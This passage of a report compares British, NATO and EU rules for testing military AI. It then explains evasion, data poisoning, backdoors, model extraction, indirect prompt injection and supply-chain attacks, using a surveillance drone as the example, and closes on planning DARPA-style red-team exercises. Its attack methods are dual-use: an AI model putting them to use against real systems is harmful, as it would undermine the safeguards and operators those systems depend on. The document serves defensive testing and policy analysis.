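It is much clearer about who approves the remaining ethical risk. The most serious cases go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body such as the Investments Approvals Committee. Moderate and minor risks stay with the part of the ministry that runs the project. Each part must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and UK Defence Journal reports that every major one has done so. Security weaknesses go to the risk owner, who must decide what to do about them.

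The level of approval depends on residual risk, which the ministry defines as the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and working as intended. Suppose the drone's designers add a filter to catch repainted trucks, and the risk rating falls from major to moderate. Approval then moves to a less senior level, even though nobody may have tried to defeat the filter. An attack test before the rating would be a good way to check that the filter works as intended, but JSP 936 does not call for one at that point.

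The duties are also somewhat flexible. A team that cannot comply must assess and manage the additional risk. The ministry's cover note describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

Version 1.1 dates from November 2024, and the ministry promised a review at least every two years, so one is due by November 2026. The Ministry of Defence still called Part 1 its principal policy framework for AI in a summary of *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), its report on the work of the senior AI officers. The Defence AI Centre has also published an AI Practitioner's Handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as a guide to developing AI in line with JSP 936. The handbook does not add compulsory duties.

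### NATO

NATO members adopted six Principles of Responsible Use for AI in Defence in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The reliability principle calls for testing and assurance of safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life. It doesn't specify methods, so a country could claim to follow it whether it used red teams or only ordinary tests. The principles are political commitments, and each country has to turn them into rules for its own forces. The Ministry of Defence considers its own ethical principles closely aligned with NATO's.

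NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board could make the commitments more concrete. According to the ministry, the board was developing a Responsible AI Certification Standard and best practice for managing risk in November 2024. Britain plans to use this work in later versions of JSP 936. It is unconfirmed whether the board has since finished the standard or whether it includes adversarial testing.

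A common standard would be most useful when allies share equipment. If Britain wanted to use another country's drone software today, the responsible British officer would have to be satisfied that it met British policy, and would need a statement of ethical assurance. The requirement is weaker when Britain shares its own AI. The officer "should" check, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with British policy. The ministry admits partners may develop or use AI in ways that do not fit British rules. A certificate could spare each country from repeating all the tests, but countries may be reluctant to share the red-team report behind it because it would list ways to defeat the system.

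NATO's principles do not name an official who accepts the remaining risk of a national system. The British officials named in JSP 936 still approve Britain's systems, even when the software comes from an ally.

### The European Union

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk civilian systems will have to resist attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples, and companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must carry out adversarial testing. But the Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes, because EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so no EU regulator will ask whether an army's drone can withstand an attack, and the army's own defence ministry has to decide what evidence it wants.

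The exclusion depends on how people use a system. If a civil protection agency flew the same drone to search for flood victims, the Act could apply. The company that supplies the ground station's language model might also have tested it under the Act, but those tests would probably not include vehicle reports or a military analyst.

The European Defence Agency, which helps EU defence ministries work together, has tried to fill part of the gap. A working group from ministries, industry and academia wrote the agency's white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025). EU defence ministries approved it in December 2024, and the agency published it in May 2025. The paper remains advice, and the agency presents it as "food for thought".

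The white paper includes a draft process for buying military AI. A ministry would assess technical risks before the critical design review, when engineers settle the design. Each risk would get one or more measurable properties, such as robustness, and the designers would add safeguards. Testers would later measure whether the safeguards work, and stakeholders would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. This order avoids the weakness in the British approach, where a safeguard can lower the risk rating before anyone tests it. However, the agency does not identify which stakeholder would accept the risk. In practice, the decision would fall to each country's authorities.

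A European Defence Agency annex on risk lists three kinds of attack that a ministry should consider: evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks. In an oracle attack, an adversary queries a model to learn how it works or what data it contains. The annex pairs risks with possible damage, metrics and mitigations, so a ministry could take a list of attack tests from it with little extra work.

Elsewhere the white paper gives deception less weight, describing the danger of someone painting tanks pink to fool a model as a very remote concern while autonomous vehicles still struggle to cross natural terrain without GPS. Yet an earlier chapter gives the example of an enemy who covers anti-aircraft batteries with vegetation overnight, so that a fighter aircraft's model no longer detects them the next day. The earlier chapter is more persuasive for the surveillance drone, because the drone's vision model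 can already find trucks and crews were hiding vehicles under branches long before armies had AI.

The paper does not assign attack tests to a particular organisation either. It recommends "product-neutral" evaluations, which would suit a tester with no stake in the product. Testing takes place largely in national centres, and the European Defence Agency (EDA) wants them to use the same procedures. The agency gathered more than 100 military, research and industry specialists in October 2024 to discuss this, according to ASDNews' *EDA Coordinates Efforts to Develop Military Testing in the Era of AI* (2024). It later issued a factsheet on a defence testing strategy for 2025 to 2035.

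### Where attacks fit in the ten-step process

Another annex describes ten levels of military AI development, numbered 0 to 9, each ending with a review and tests. The European Defence Agency lists software for attacking models in a separate chapter but does not include an attack test in any of the ten reviews. The stages suggested below for attacking the drone are therefore inferences from what each level already examines.

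Level 0 is theoretical work. The head of the laboratory usually reviews the ideas and the mathematics, and there is nothing to attack yet. At Level 1, researchers run small experiments on sample data, perhaps a few hundred pictures of trucks. The agency already wants them to consider security and to keep version records of code, models and data, which will help to trace any poisoned images found later. They could also write down who might attack the drone and what the attacker would want.

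At Level 2, developers move the work into simulation and write a formal document of research requirements, with checks for each one. It is easy to add an enemy to the requirements at this stage. At Level 3, they turn the research code into a sound prototype and work out which situations are most critical and why. Those situations should include deliberate hiding as well as fog and darkness.

The first serious attack on the vision model fits at Level 4, the proof of concept, because developers need real, representative data by then. Testers could alter the look of vehicles in real footage and count how many the model misses. They may not need the vendor's full cooperation, because one toolkit in the annex, from the German company IABG, can run most of its evaluation methods with black-box access, where testers see only the model's outputs. An enemy who stole the model could also examine its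 inner workings.

At Level 5 the model becomes part of a larger application, and developers must complete the verification and validation work they began earlier. They must explain how they divided an endless range of situations into test scenarios, and analyse the risks of the scenarios they left out. If nobody has tested the drone against attack by this stage, developers ought to include that gap in the analysis. This may be the most useful review for an official who wants to know what the tests missed.

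At level 6, developers bring the software up to product quality. They collect negative examples, such as images the model gets wrong, and use them to test its robustness. Successful attacks are a good source of these examples. The ground station's language model is also ready for a prompt-injection test at this stage.

Level 7 connects the drone to existing military systems. The agency recommends metamorphic testing, which checks that a known change in the input produces the expected change in the output. For instance, if testers mirror a video frame, the marks around the trucks should move to the other side. It also recommends data intervention tests, which look for data errors at various points in the pipeline. A red team could adapt the first method by searching for the input change that does the most harm, and the second by tampering with the marks on their way to the language model.

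A full red-team exercise fits best at Level 8, when the drone is in its final form and officials are about to decide whether to deploy it. Soldiers, an analyst and a blue team can all take part. The agency calls for regular stress tests at this level, but its examples are accidents and everyday changes, such as a data supplier switching formats without warning.

Level 9 is monitoring after deployment. If developers change any component of the deployed version, the system has to go back to Level 7 or earlier, so testers should also repeat the relevant attacks. That could take far too long in wartime. In its white paper, the European Defence Agency expects some models to need retraining overnight before the next mission, and concedes that the usual stages may not fit into that time. An automated set of known attacks could probably run in a night, but a human team looking for new ones would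 need longer. The agency proposes working with the authorities that approve systems to develop faster ways of qualifying updates, and relying more on monitoring while the system is running.

### The three compared

| | Britain | NATO | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | JSP 936, Part 1 | Principles of Responsible Use | European Defence Agency white paper and annexes |
| Status | Binding within the ministry, with room for exceptions | Political commitment | Guidance |
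| Adversarial testing | Threat analysis compulsory; no red team required | Testing expected; method left open | Attack risks and tools listed; no attack test required |
| Who tests | Project teams and suppliers; no attacker named | Each country | National testers; no attacker named |
| Who accepts remaining risk | Officials chosen by level of ethical risk; risk owner for security weaknesses | National authorities | "Stakeholders", in practice national authorities |
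| Current version | Version 1.1, November 2024; review due by November 2026 | Principles from 2021; certification standard in development in November 2024, later status unconfirmed | Version 1.0, May 2025 |

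## What each kind of attack reveals about an AI system

An enemy who wants a surveillance drone to miss a column of trucks could repaint the trucks, slip doctored pictures into the vision model's training data, or break into the ground station and delete the alerts. The analyst gets no warning in any of these cases, but each attack exposes a different fault: the model depends on the trucks' paint, the training database accepts pictures from anyone, or the ground station's computer is badly protected. If a red team records only that the trucks got through, the drone's owners won't know which fault to fix.

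*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of these attacks, classifies them partly by whether the attacker wants to make a system unusable, make it produce wrong outputs, or extract information about the model and its training data. For generative AI it adds misuse, in which somebody gets around a model's restrictions. It also classifies attacks by what the attacker controls and knows, from black-box access up to white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model.

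MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of adversary behaviour, traces an intrusion through 16 tactics, such as reconnaissance and data theft. MITRE now updates it monthly, and one recent project helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques (MITRE, 2026). The catalogue grades techniques by the evidence behind them. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the grade "Feasible" means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, so a red team can't take the grade as proof that enemies use it.

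| Attack | What the attacker must control | What fails | Defence under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Something the sensor picks up | The model's decision | Robust training, other sensors |
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | What the model learns | Records of origin, data filters |
| Backdoor | Usually training data and a later input | The model, when the trigger is present | Data protection, monitoring in use |
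| Model extraction | Repeated queries | The model's secrecy | Query limits, access control |
| Prompt injection | Text that a language model reads | The separation of instructions from data | Limited permissions, human checks |
| Supply-chain tampering | A component from outside | Trust in the supplier | Integrity checks, testing of components |
| Network intrusion | An account or computer near the model | Conventional security | Access control, separated networks |

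### Evasion

An evasion attack leaves the model alone and changes only its input, so the attacker may control nothing except the look of a truck.

A linear model shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose the model multiplies each input, such as the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight, and adds up the results to get a score. It reports a truck if the score is above zero. An attacker who may move each input by at most e does best to lower every input with a positive weight and raise every input with a negative one, each by the full e. All the changes then push the score the same way, and the largest possible shift is

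e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 1,000 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.02, the absolute weights sum to 20. If e is 0.05, meaning that no pixel changes by more than a twentieth of its range, the score can move by 1.0. That is enough to make the model miss any truck it had reported with a score below 1.0.

Random noise does far less damage than a deliberate attack. If every weight has a size of 0.02 and each of 1,000 pixels moves up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.03 (0.05 × 0.02 × √1,000). A drone that passes a test with a noisy camera can therefore still fail against an attacker who knows which way to change each pixel.

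Paint on a truck affects fewer pixels but can change each one more. In the same model, changing 100 pixels by 0.5 each also shifts the score by 1.0.

Near any one image, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model, with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient measures how much the score responds to a slight change in each pixel. Calculating it directly requires white-box access. An attacker without that access can estimate it by querying the model, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also design the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

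A successful evasion attack shows that the model's decision depends on features an enemy can alter without changing what the object is. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model as they train it and add the altered images, correctly labelled, to the training data. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat on normal images. Developers can also try to prove mathematically that no change below a given size can flip a decision, but such proofs take a lot of computation for large networks and cover only the kinds of change the developers specified.

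Testers have to tailor their attacks to each defence. Vassilev and colleagues describe how one group of researchers defeated 13 published defences this way, so surviving a set of familiar attacks is weak evidence that a new defence works. Real attackers may not use optimisation at all. In a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. A red team testing the drone should probably try mud and branches before computing optimised attacks.

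### From the laboratory to the field

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes the closest public experiment to the drone case. Woo and Lee had white-box access to a vehicle detector for aerial images and designed printed patterns against it, some for the roof of a car and others for the ground around the car. When they pasted the patterns into images, the ground pattern worked best, cutting the detector's confidence that an object was present by 86% on average. Outdoors, from about 40 metres up, the roof pattern worked better, reducing confidence to between 20% and 34% of the normal level, while the ground pattern left it at 43% in one test and 75% in another. A red team that relied on the digital results would therefore have chosen the less effective pattern for outdoor use.

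The roof pattern's effect also depended on the light. From a drone at 60 metres, it reduced confidence to 21% of normal in a test in the shade, but only to 51% and 75% in two tests in the sun.

Woo and Lee also included a random pattern as a control, and many red-team reports would benefit from having one. In the digital tests, the detector scored 56% on a standard measure of accuracy with no pattern, 20% with a random pattern on the roof, and 6% with the optimised pattern. For the roof pattern on this measure, covering the roof accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost, although Woo and Lee credit optimisation with most of the damage. Without a control, a red team could report an AI vulnerability when covering the roof with a tarpaulin would have caused most of the drop.

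Woo and Lee tested weather only by simulation. Rain, snow, fog and changes of light and colour reduced the detector's accuracy from 56% to 34% with no attacker present. They conclude that designing patterns for bad weather doesn't help the attacker. Their results for the detector's confidence support this, but its accuracy was lower with these patterns in all six comparisons, so it would be unwise to count on rain as a defence.

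Most physical experiments take place at much shorter distances than the several hundred metres at which a drone may fly. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), patterns worn by volunteers worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. An attack on traffic signs in *The Outline of Deception* (2025) succeeded nearly 80% of the time when the researchers knew the model, but less often as the camera moved away. For *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed a pedestrian from 20 metres down to zero and acknowledged that they could not keep weather, light and position strictly constant. These results are weak evidence of how such attacks would work against a drone, because a truck seen from that height fills only a small part of the picture.

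Some attacks lose more effectiveness than others between simulation and physical testing. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) tested camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car, which succeeded in 66% to 73% of physical tests, a lower rate than in simulation. By contrast, the attack on a robot in *Beyond the Patch* (2026) lost only a little effectiveness and kept working in dim, bright and changing light. Its designers had varied the lighting while optimising the surface of the object used in the attack, as a competent enemy would.

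The rest of the system can also reduce an attack's effect. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that on a real robot, smoothing of the arm's path and mechanical redundancy partly compensate for the model's bad decisions. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes commercial driving systems that store a detected sign until the car has passed it, so an attacker trying to hide the sign must prevent every detection until then. A drone that tracked vehicles from frame to frame might gain similar protection. If a pattern hid a truck in 90% of frames, and frames were independent, the truck would stay hidden through 20 frames only 12% of the time (0.9^20). Consecutive frames look alike, so the real figure could be much higher, but the success rate per image still doesn't measure an attack's effect on a mission.

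Simulation can also miss real failures. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), 28 changes to a robot's input looked harmless in simulation but sent the physical robot out of bounds. The simulator caught about two thirds of the changes that caused physical failures. Testers can use a simulator to find faults cheaply, but a clean result in simulation doesn't show that a drone has none.

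Adding a second sensor may not protect a system when the first is attacked, even though paint that confuses a camera needn't confuse a radar. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine the two. Using recorded driving data, they degraded one sensor at a time, with blur and lens distortion for the camera and three kinds of tampering for the radar. Moderate attacks on the camera severely damaged object detection and distance estimates, even though the radar data were intact. Attacks on the radar did less damage. The researchers attribute this to the models' heavy dependence on the camera's dense detail and their tendency to filter or down-weight the sparse radar points. For the drone, testers should blind the camera and check whether the other sensor takes over.

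An enemy can also target several sensors at once. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes 3D-printed objects that fooled camera and lidar (laser ranging) at the same time in 2021, and a single object designed in 2024 to fool camera, lidar and radar.

None of these experiments took place in combat conditions, and according to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, the operational risks remain largely unknown.

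### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that a model learns something the attacker wants. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, and ordinary accuracy measures usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning affects only a few chosen cases. Suppose an attacker teaches a vision model to ignore one type of missile launcher, which appears in 20 of 10,000 benchmark images. The benchmark score falls by at most 0.2 percentage points, which a tester would probably attribute to chance.

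A successful poisoning test shows that the developers used data without knowing where it came from or who could change it. It tests records of the data's origin, access controls and filters for unusual images. The filters work best against bulk poisoning, because a few careful changes don't stand out. If an army retrains a drone on video that the drone records, an enemy can also add to the training data by driving past the camera.

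A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The vision model might find trucks normally, except when a truck carries a particular symbol. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input, although an attacker with access to the training code can insert a backdoor there instead. The defender can therefore usually stop the attack at either of two points, the training data or the later input.

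The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, concluded that testing an AI system for every possible backdoor trigger is intractable. A square of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has 2^100 possible patterns, or about 10^30. At a billion tests a second, a tester would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. A near match often sets off a backdoor, which shortens the search, but the calculation leaves out colour, size, position and every trigger that isn't a small square. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers, as well as patterns that move around the image or spread across all of it.

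The National Academies proposed two alternatives, making poisoning difficult and monitoring the model's performance during use. Testers would check the monitor by making the model fail through a simulated backdoor and seeing whether the monitor detected the failure. The committee had in mind attacks that degrade overall performance. A backdoor that hides one truck is much harder to catch this way, because to a monitor that receives only the model's output, a road with a hidden truck looks the same as an empty one.

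Two years later, Vassilev and colleagues reviewed a large literature on backdoor defences and found that the defences only partly solve the problem. Some methods try to reconstruct the trigger from the model, and others inspect the model for signs of tampering. Most are designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers and are likely to be less effective against newer triggers that change with the image. One inspection method requires users to train thousands of comparison models first.

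According to the taxonomy, a more basic obstacle is that testers cannot distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data without making assumptions about the attack. A vision model might rightly learn that a red cross marks an ambulance, and it can learn a false rule from a planted symbol in the same way. If testers assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, they can find and remove the images that introduced it, but an attacker may use a weaker backdoor.

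Developers can also limit the effect of malicious training images without searching for triggers. They divide the training images into, say, 100 groups, train a separate model on each and let the models vote. Each image an attacker adds goes into only one group, so it can corrupt at most one vote. If 80 models vote "truck" and 20 vote "no truck", the attacker needs at least 30 added images to force even a tie, whatever the trigger looks like. However, each model learns from only a hundredth of the data, which is likely to reduce accuracy, and an attacker who can add thousands of images can still change the result.

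### Model extraction

Successful model extraction shows that a model's outputs reveal enough to build a useful copy. It tests the limits on queries, the checks on who may submit them, and the decisions about what the model returns. A model that returns exact confidence scores reveals more than one that returns only "truck" or "no truck".

The main danger for the army is that an enemy can use a copy of the model to develop evasion attacks offline, which ATLAS describes as difficult to mitigate. A red team should therefore test the attacks it develops on its copy against the real drone. If they fail, the vendor may have lost some intellectual property, but the extraction hasn't yet helped anyone hide a truck from the drone.

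An enemy can hardly send queries to a drone in flight, but they might capture one or buy a civilian product with the same vision model. They may not need to do either, because many developers start from public models and datasets. ATLAS grades the collection of such public material as "Realized". The National Academies add that an enemy who sees the training and test data can work out how to make the system fail, even without altering the data.

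### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, with no firm barrier between them. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, in which a user types the instructions, from indirect ones, in which the instructions are in material that the model reads on someone else's behalf.

The drone's language model receives marks from the vision model, and an enemy has little room to hide an instruction in them. The risk grows if the army also gives the language model intercepted messages or local news reports, because an enemy can write those. If an injected instruction changes the language model's report, the designers have let outside text influence it as much as an operator's orders do.

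How much this matters depends on what the model is allowed to do. If it can only draft reports, an analyst who compares the report with the video may catch the change. If it can also send reports or search other databases, the attacker can use it to do the same. The test therefore examines permissions and the analyst's habits as much as the model's resistance. Because outputs vary, *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) recommends combining the results of many runs under the same conditions.

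### Supply-chain tampering

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker controls something the developers bring in from outside, such as a software library, a dataset or a model trained by someone else. Malicious code in a model file, which section 1512 lists among its threats, is close to a conventional security problem, and a scanner may find it. Altered weights are harder to detect because the file contains only numbers. A digital signature can confirm that the file hasn't changed since the supplier signed it, but not that it was clean at the time.

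Retraining a model doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors designed to survive when a customer retrains a model's last layers on clean data. A vendor that downloads a public vision model and adapts it to recognize military trucks could unknowingly pass on such a backdoor.

Attackers can impair a robot by tampering with the objects in its training simulator. In *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026), researchers altered collision meshes, the shapes that a simulator uses to calculate contact between objects. In 360 physical trials, robots trained in the simulator then performed worse at grasping all three test objects. Developers who check only images and model files would miss this tampering.

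A successful attack on an outside component shows which supplier the programme trusted without checking. The National Academies consider the supply chain the main source of adversarial risk before an AI component is integrated into a larger system, and recommend a well-resourced red team during developmental testing.

### Intrusion into the network, and faults that combine

The National Academies expect most attacks on military AI to start with ordinary cyber access to its data, model, software or outputs. For example, an intruder who can edit a drone's reports doesn't need to understand machine learning. A successful intrusion of this kind tests passwords, software updates and the separation of networks, but it doesn't measure the quality of the drone's vision model.

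The committee argued in a 2023 finding that research on AI attacks had concentrated on white-box attacks, in which the attacker has unimpeded access to the model, and that ordinary protections should make such access impractical. This is a fair criticism of some laboratory work, but an attacker can repaint a truck without access to a network, and the committee itself notes that attacks designed on one model can transfer to another. The argument also depends on the protections holding, since white-box attacks become practical once an intruder has copied the model's weights.

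ATLAS gives more detail on how an intruder gets from the network to the model. The intruder may move into model registries or training pipelines, and keep access by leaving behind poisoned data or altered models. Reinstalling the ground station's software, for example, wouldn't remove a backdoor from the vision model.

An intrusion and a model fault can also cause a failure together even when each looks tolerable alone. Suppose the drone marks a truck whenever the vision model's confidence is at least 0.5. The model's testers paint a truck, and confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.6, but the drone still marks it, so the model passes. In a separate test, a cyber team breaks into the ground station and raises the threshold to 0.7. Ordinary trucks score 0.9 and still appear on the analyst's screen, so the team reports unauthorised access to a setting but no mission effect. If both changes were made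 at once, the drone would not mark the painted truck, because its score of 0.6 is below the new threshold.

An enemy who both paints the trucks and raises the detection threshold gets the column through, because the painted trucks score 0.6, which is now below the threshold. The analyst has little reason to suspect anything, since the system still detects other trucks. A benchmark might show slightly worse detection of distant or half-hidden vehicles, but only if someone reran it with the altered threshold.

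The model's testers assumed the settings were safe, and the cyber team assumed the trucks were unpainted. The published studies that Sinha and colleagues reviewed are divided in the same way. To find the combined failure, someone has to ask the model's testers what they could do with the cyber team's access to the threshold.

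## How a simulated attack is planned and run

Two teams had tested the painted trucks and the raised detection threshold separately, so neither found that the combination would defeat the drone. To catch such a failure, one team must be allowed to attack the trucks' appearance, the model and the network in the same run. DARPA designed SABER, its programme for operational AI red-teaming, to hold such exercises, first on self-driving ground vehicles and then on drones.

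In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025), the Army lieutenant colonel who manages the programme, told prospective bidders that the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems are unknown. He argued that most academic work ignored the system around the model, and that the Pentagon lacked testing grounds, adequate tools and certification rules for AI red teams.

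DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks could achieve in the field. That is reasonable for an attack on the model alone, but not for a combined attack such as the one using paint and a changed threshold.

Bastian's formal hypothesis is narrower than his claim about unknown risks. He proposes that a red team can assess these systems better with the latest techniques of four kinds than without them:

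- physical techniques, which change the surroundings, for instance with printed patterns or projected light
- adversarial AI techniques, which work out what inputs will mislead a model
- cyber techniques, which get the team into databases, sensors or models
- electronic warfare, which uses radio waves or other directed energy to disrupt sensors

A team might steal a model's weights over the network, use them to calculate a pattern that misleads the model, and print the pattern on glare-resistant material. DARPA calls a sequence of such steps an "AI kill chain".

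### Choosing the mission and the adversary

Organisers first choose a mission and an adversary who wants it to fail. For the surveillance drone, the mission might be to report a column of trucks before it leaves a valley. The adversary could be a transport unit that camouflages its trucks with paint and branches, or an intelligence service that can break into the ground station. Sinha and colleagues recommend profiling the adversary's goals, resources and usual methods, and updating the profile as new intelligence arrives. They criticise AI red teams for neglecting this, because a team without a realistic adversary in mind may perfect an elaborate attack when an easier one would achieve the same result.

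Planners can narrow down the list of attacks before trying any on the drone. *The DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (Department of War, 2026) describes a wargame-like exercise that explores how cyberattacks would affect a system's ability to carry out its mission. The drone's engineers and analysts could ask what would happen if an intruder delayed the video by ten minutes or deleted one alert in three. Their answers are only informed guesses, so they are better for choosing which attacks to run live than for predicting the results.

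DARPA chose two missions for SABER and planned a nine-month exercise for each:

| | Ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
|---|---|---|
| Months of the programme | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
| Mission | Cross terrain to a set point | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Red team's aim | Slow or stop the vehicle | Make the mission fail |
| Main measure | Average speed | Mission success rate |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar | Cameras, possibly thermal |
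| Site for planning purposes | Seattle, Washington | West Point, New York |

Bastian reasons that the two systems differ enough in viewpoint, lighting, sensors and movement for attack methods developed on them to apply to new systems. Two systems are a small sample, though, particularly as DARPA excluded generative AI. SABER is therefore of little use for testing the language model that writes the surveillance drone's reports.

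Average speed alone also doesn't show whether a mission succeeded. A supply vehicle that slows from 30 to 20 kilometres an hour may still arrive in time, or it may miss the only hour when a bridge is open. Organisers would have to set a deadline to judge whether the delay mattered.

DARPA divides the participants into three groups. Contractors develop attack tools and combine them into a toolkit. Blue teams, DARPA's name for the developers of the vehicles and drones, lend their systems and support the experiments. A government team plans the exercises, carries out attacks alongside the contractors and measures the results. Because the government team grades its own attacks, an independent scorer would make the results more convincing.

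### Deciding how much the team knows

A red team that starts with no information about a system may spend the whole exercise looking for a way in. Cyber testers have long dealt with this by splitting the work into two phases. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (2014), described an open, cooperative phase in which testers read documents, inspect equipment, interview staff, scan the system and test passwords. What they learn can substitute for an enemy's reconnaissance. In the second phase, the team attacks as an adversary would. DOT&E (2018) kept this order in its guidance and asked testers to determine how the attacks affect the mission.

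In its call for proposals, DARPA said the SABER team would get no passwords, pre-installed backdoors or model weights before an attack. Less than three weeks later, DARPA told bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that experiments would cover white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box access. Grey-box access means partial knowledge of the model, and with hidden-box access the team presumably cannot query it. The two statements are compatible if the team receives the weights in some experiments and has to steal them in others.

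Varying the team's access is worthwhile because it can show which secrets matter. Suppose a pattern designed with access to the drone's model weights hides the column in 12 of 20 runs, and a pattern designed without them hides it in 3 of 20. The army then has a strong reason to guard the weights. If the second figure were 11, secrecy would add little protection, and the money would be better spent on improving the model or adding a second sensor.

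### Writing the rules of engagement

According to Sinha and colleagues, the rules of engagement set the threat model, the legal conditions, and the limits on what the team may do. They should also state who reports a flaw to whom, how soon the owners must act on it, and when anyone may publish. The owners specify what they want to learn and protect testers who act in good faith.

For the surveillance drone, the rules might let the team repaint trucks, jam the video link on one frequency and change settings at the ground station, but forbid it to touch the flight controls. The rules would name a safety officer who can stop a run at any moment, for example if the drone drifts towards a road with civilian traffic. They should require the team to log every action, because otherwise nobody can tell afterwards whether the team or an ordinary fault caused a missing alert.

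DARPA's main rule for SABER is that the red team's attacks must target the AI. The team may break into a vehicle's computer to steal model weights, or alter the weights so that the vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly. In its answers to bidders, DARPA also said it was not interested in attacks on the blue team's command-and-control nodes. These limits keep the team focused on the least understood part of the system, but a real enemy who could take over the steering would have little reason to attack the model. SABER can therefore measure how much risk the AI adds, but not the total risk of sending the vehicle into battle.

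The boundary will sometimes be hard to apply. DARPA told one bidder that tampering with the environment a model runs in counts as a valid attack, but its call for proposals excludes direct manipulation of components downstream of the AI. The drone's detection threshold could be allowed or excluded as a target, depending on whether it belongs to the vision software or to the analyst's display. Organisers should settle such cases in writing beforehand, or the team may avoid the setting that makes a combined attack work.

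Rules can also govern what the blue team does. One bidder asked whether the blue team would be certain to retrain its model on data that the red team had poisoned. DARPA did not guarantee this, but said it would test poisoned data pipelines. If the blue team never retrains on the poisoned data, the poisoning cannot affect the model, and the exercise does not test the model's resistance to it.

### Recording performance without an attack

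Before attacking, organisers need to know how often the mission succeeds when nobody interferes. The mission effect is then

success rate without attack − success rate under attack

Suppose the drone flies 20 times without an attack, and in 18 runs the analyst reports the column before it leaves the valley. The red team then attacks in another 20 runs, and the analyst reports the column in time in 11. The success rate falls from 90% to 55%, so the mission effect is 35 percentage points. With so few runs, the true effect could be quite different.

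Without the first 20 runs, the organisers might blame the attack for all nine failures in the second 20. They would expect about two failures even without the attack, which leaves about seven attributable to it, or 35% of the runs. The comparison works only if the two sets of runs are otherwise alike. If all the unattacked runs took place on a clear morning and all the attacked ones at dusk, the organisers would partly be measuring the effect of the light. Mixing attacked and unattacked runs in random order takes little effort and helps to avoid this problem.

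The effect on the mission can be much smaller than the attack success rate. In the same example, the paint might stop the model from marking the trucks in 15 of the 20 attacked runs, but the analyst might still spot the column in the raw video in six of those 15. Adding the five runs in which the paint failed gives 11 successful missions. The attack on the model succeeded 75% of the time but lowered the mission success rate by only 35 percentage points, to 55%.

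In SABER, DARPA divides performance under attack by normal performance instead of subtracting one from the other. For the drone, that gives 55/90, or about 61%. A second drone whose success rate fell from 40% to 5% would show the same 35-point effect as the first, but it would keep only an eighth of its normal performance. Readers can tell the two drones apart only if the testers also report the original success rates.

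The first of the four experiments in each SABER exercise provides a baseline for the attackers. It takes place in month one, when the red team uses only existing tools and methods. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* reports that the organisers will set baselines for both the blue and the red teams. The blue team's baseline measures how well the vehicle drives undisturbed, and the red team's measures how much harm attackers could do before the contractors supplied anything new.

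### Attacking and watching the operators

Each SABER experiment runs on site for about a week. DARPA wants conditions as close as possible to real use, including a working pipeline for retraining the model. The team must deal with real weather and light, and with several sensors at once.

Bidders asked whether they could watch the vehicles and adjust their attacks. DARPA replied that the red team would learn from the assessments but would have no back-and-forth with the blue team. This rule is sensible because a developer who explains why an attack failed gives the red team help that an enemy would not get.

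DARPA will also judge the team by its effect on the decisions of a human "on the loop", who supervises the machine and can step in. It plans to experiment with how stealthy the attacks are. Both matter because an operator may rescue a mission the software has lost, or abandon one that was going well.

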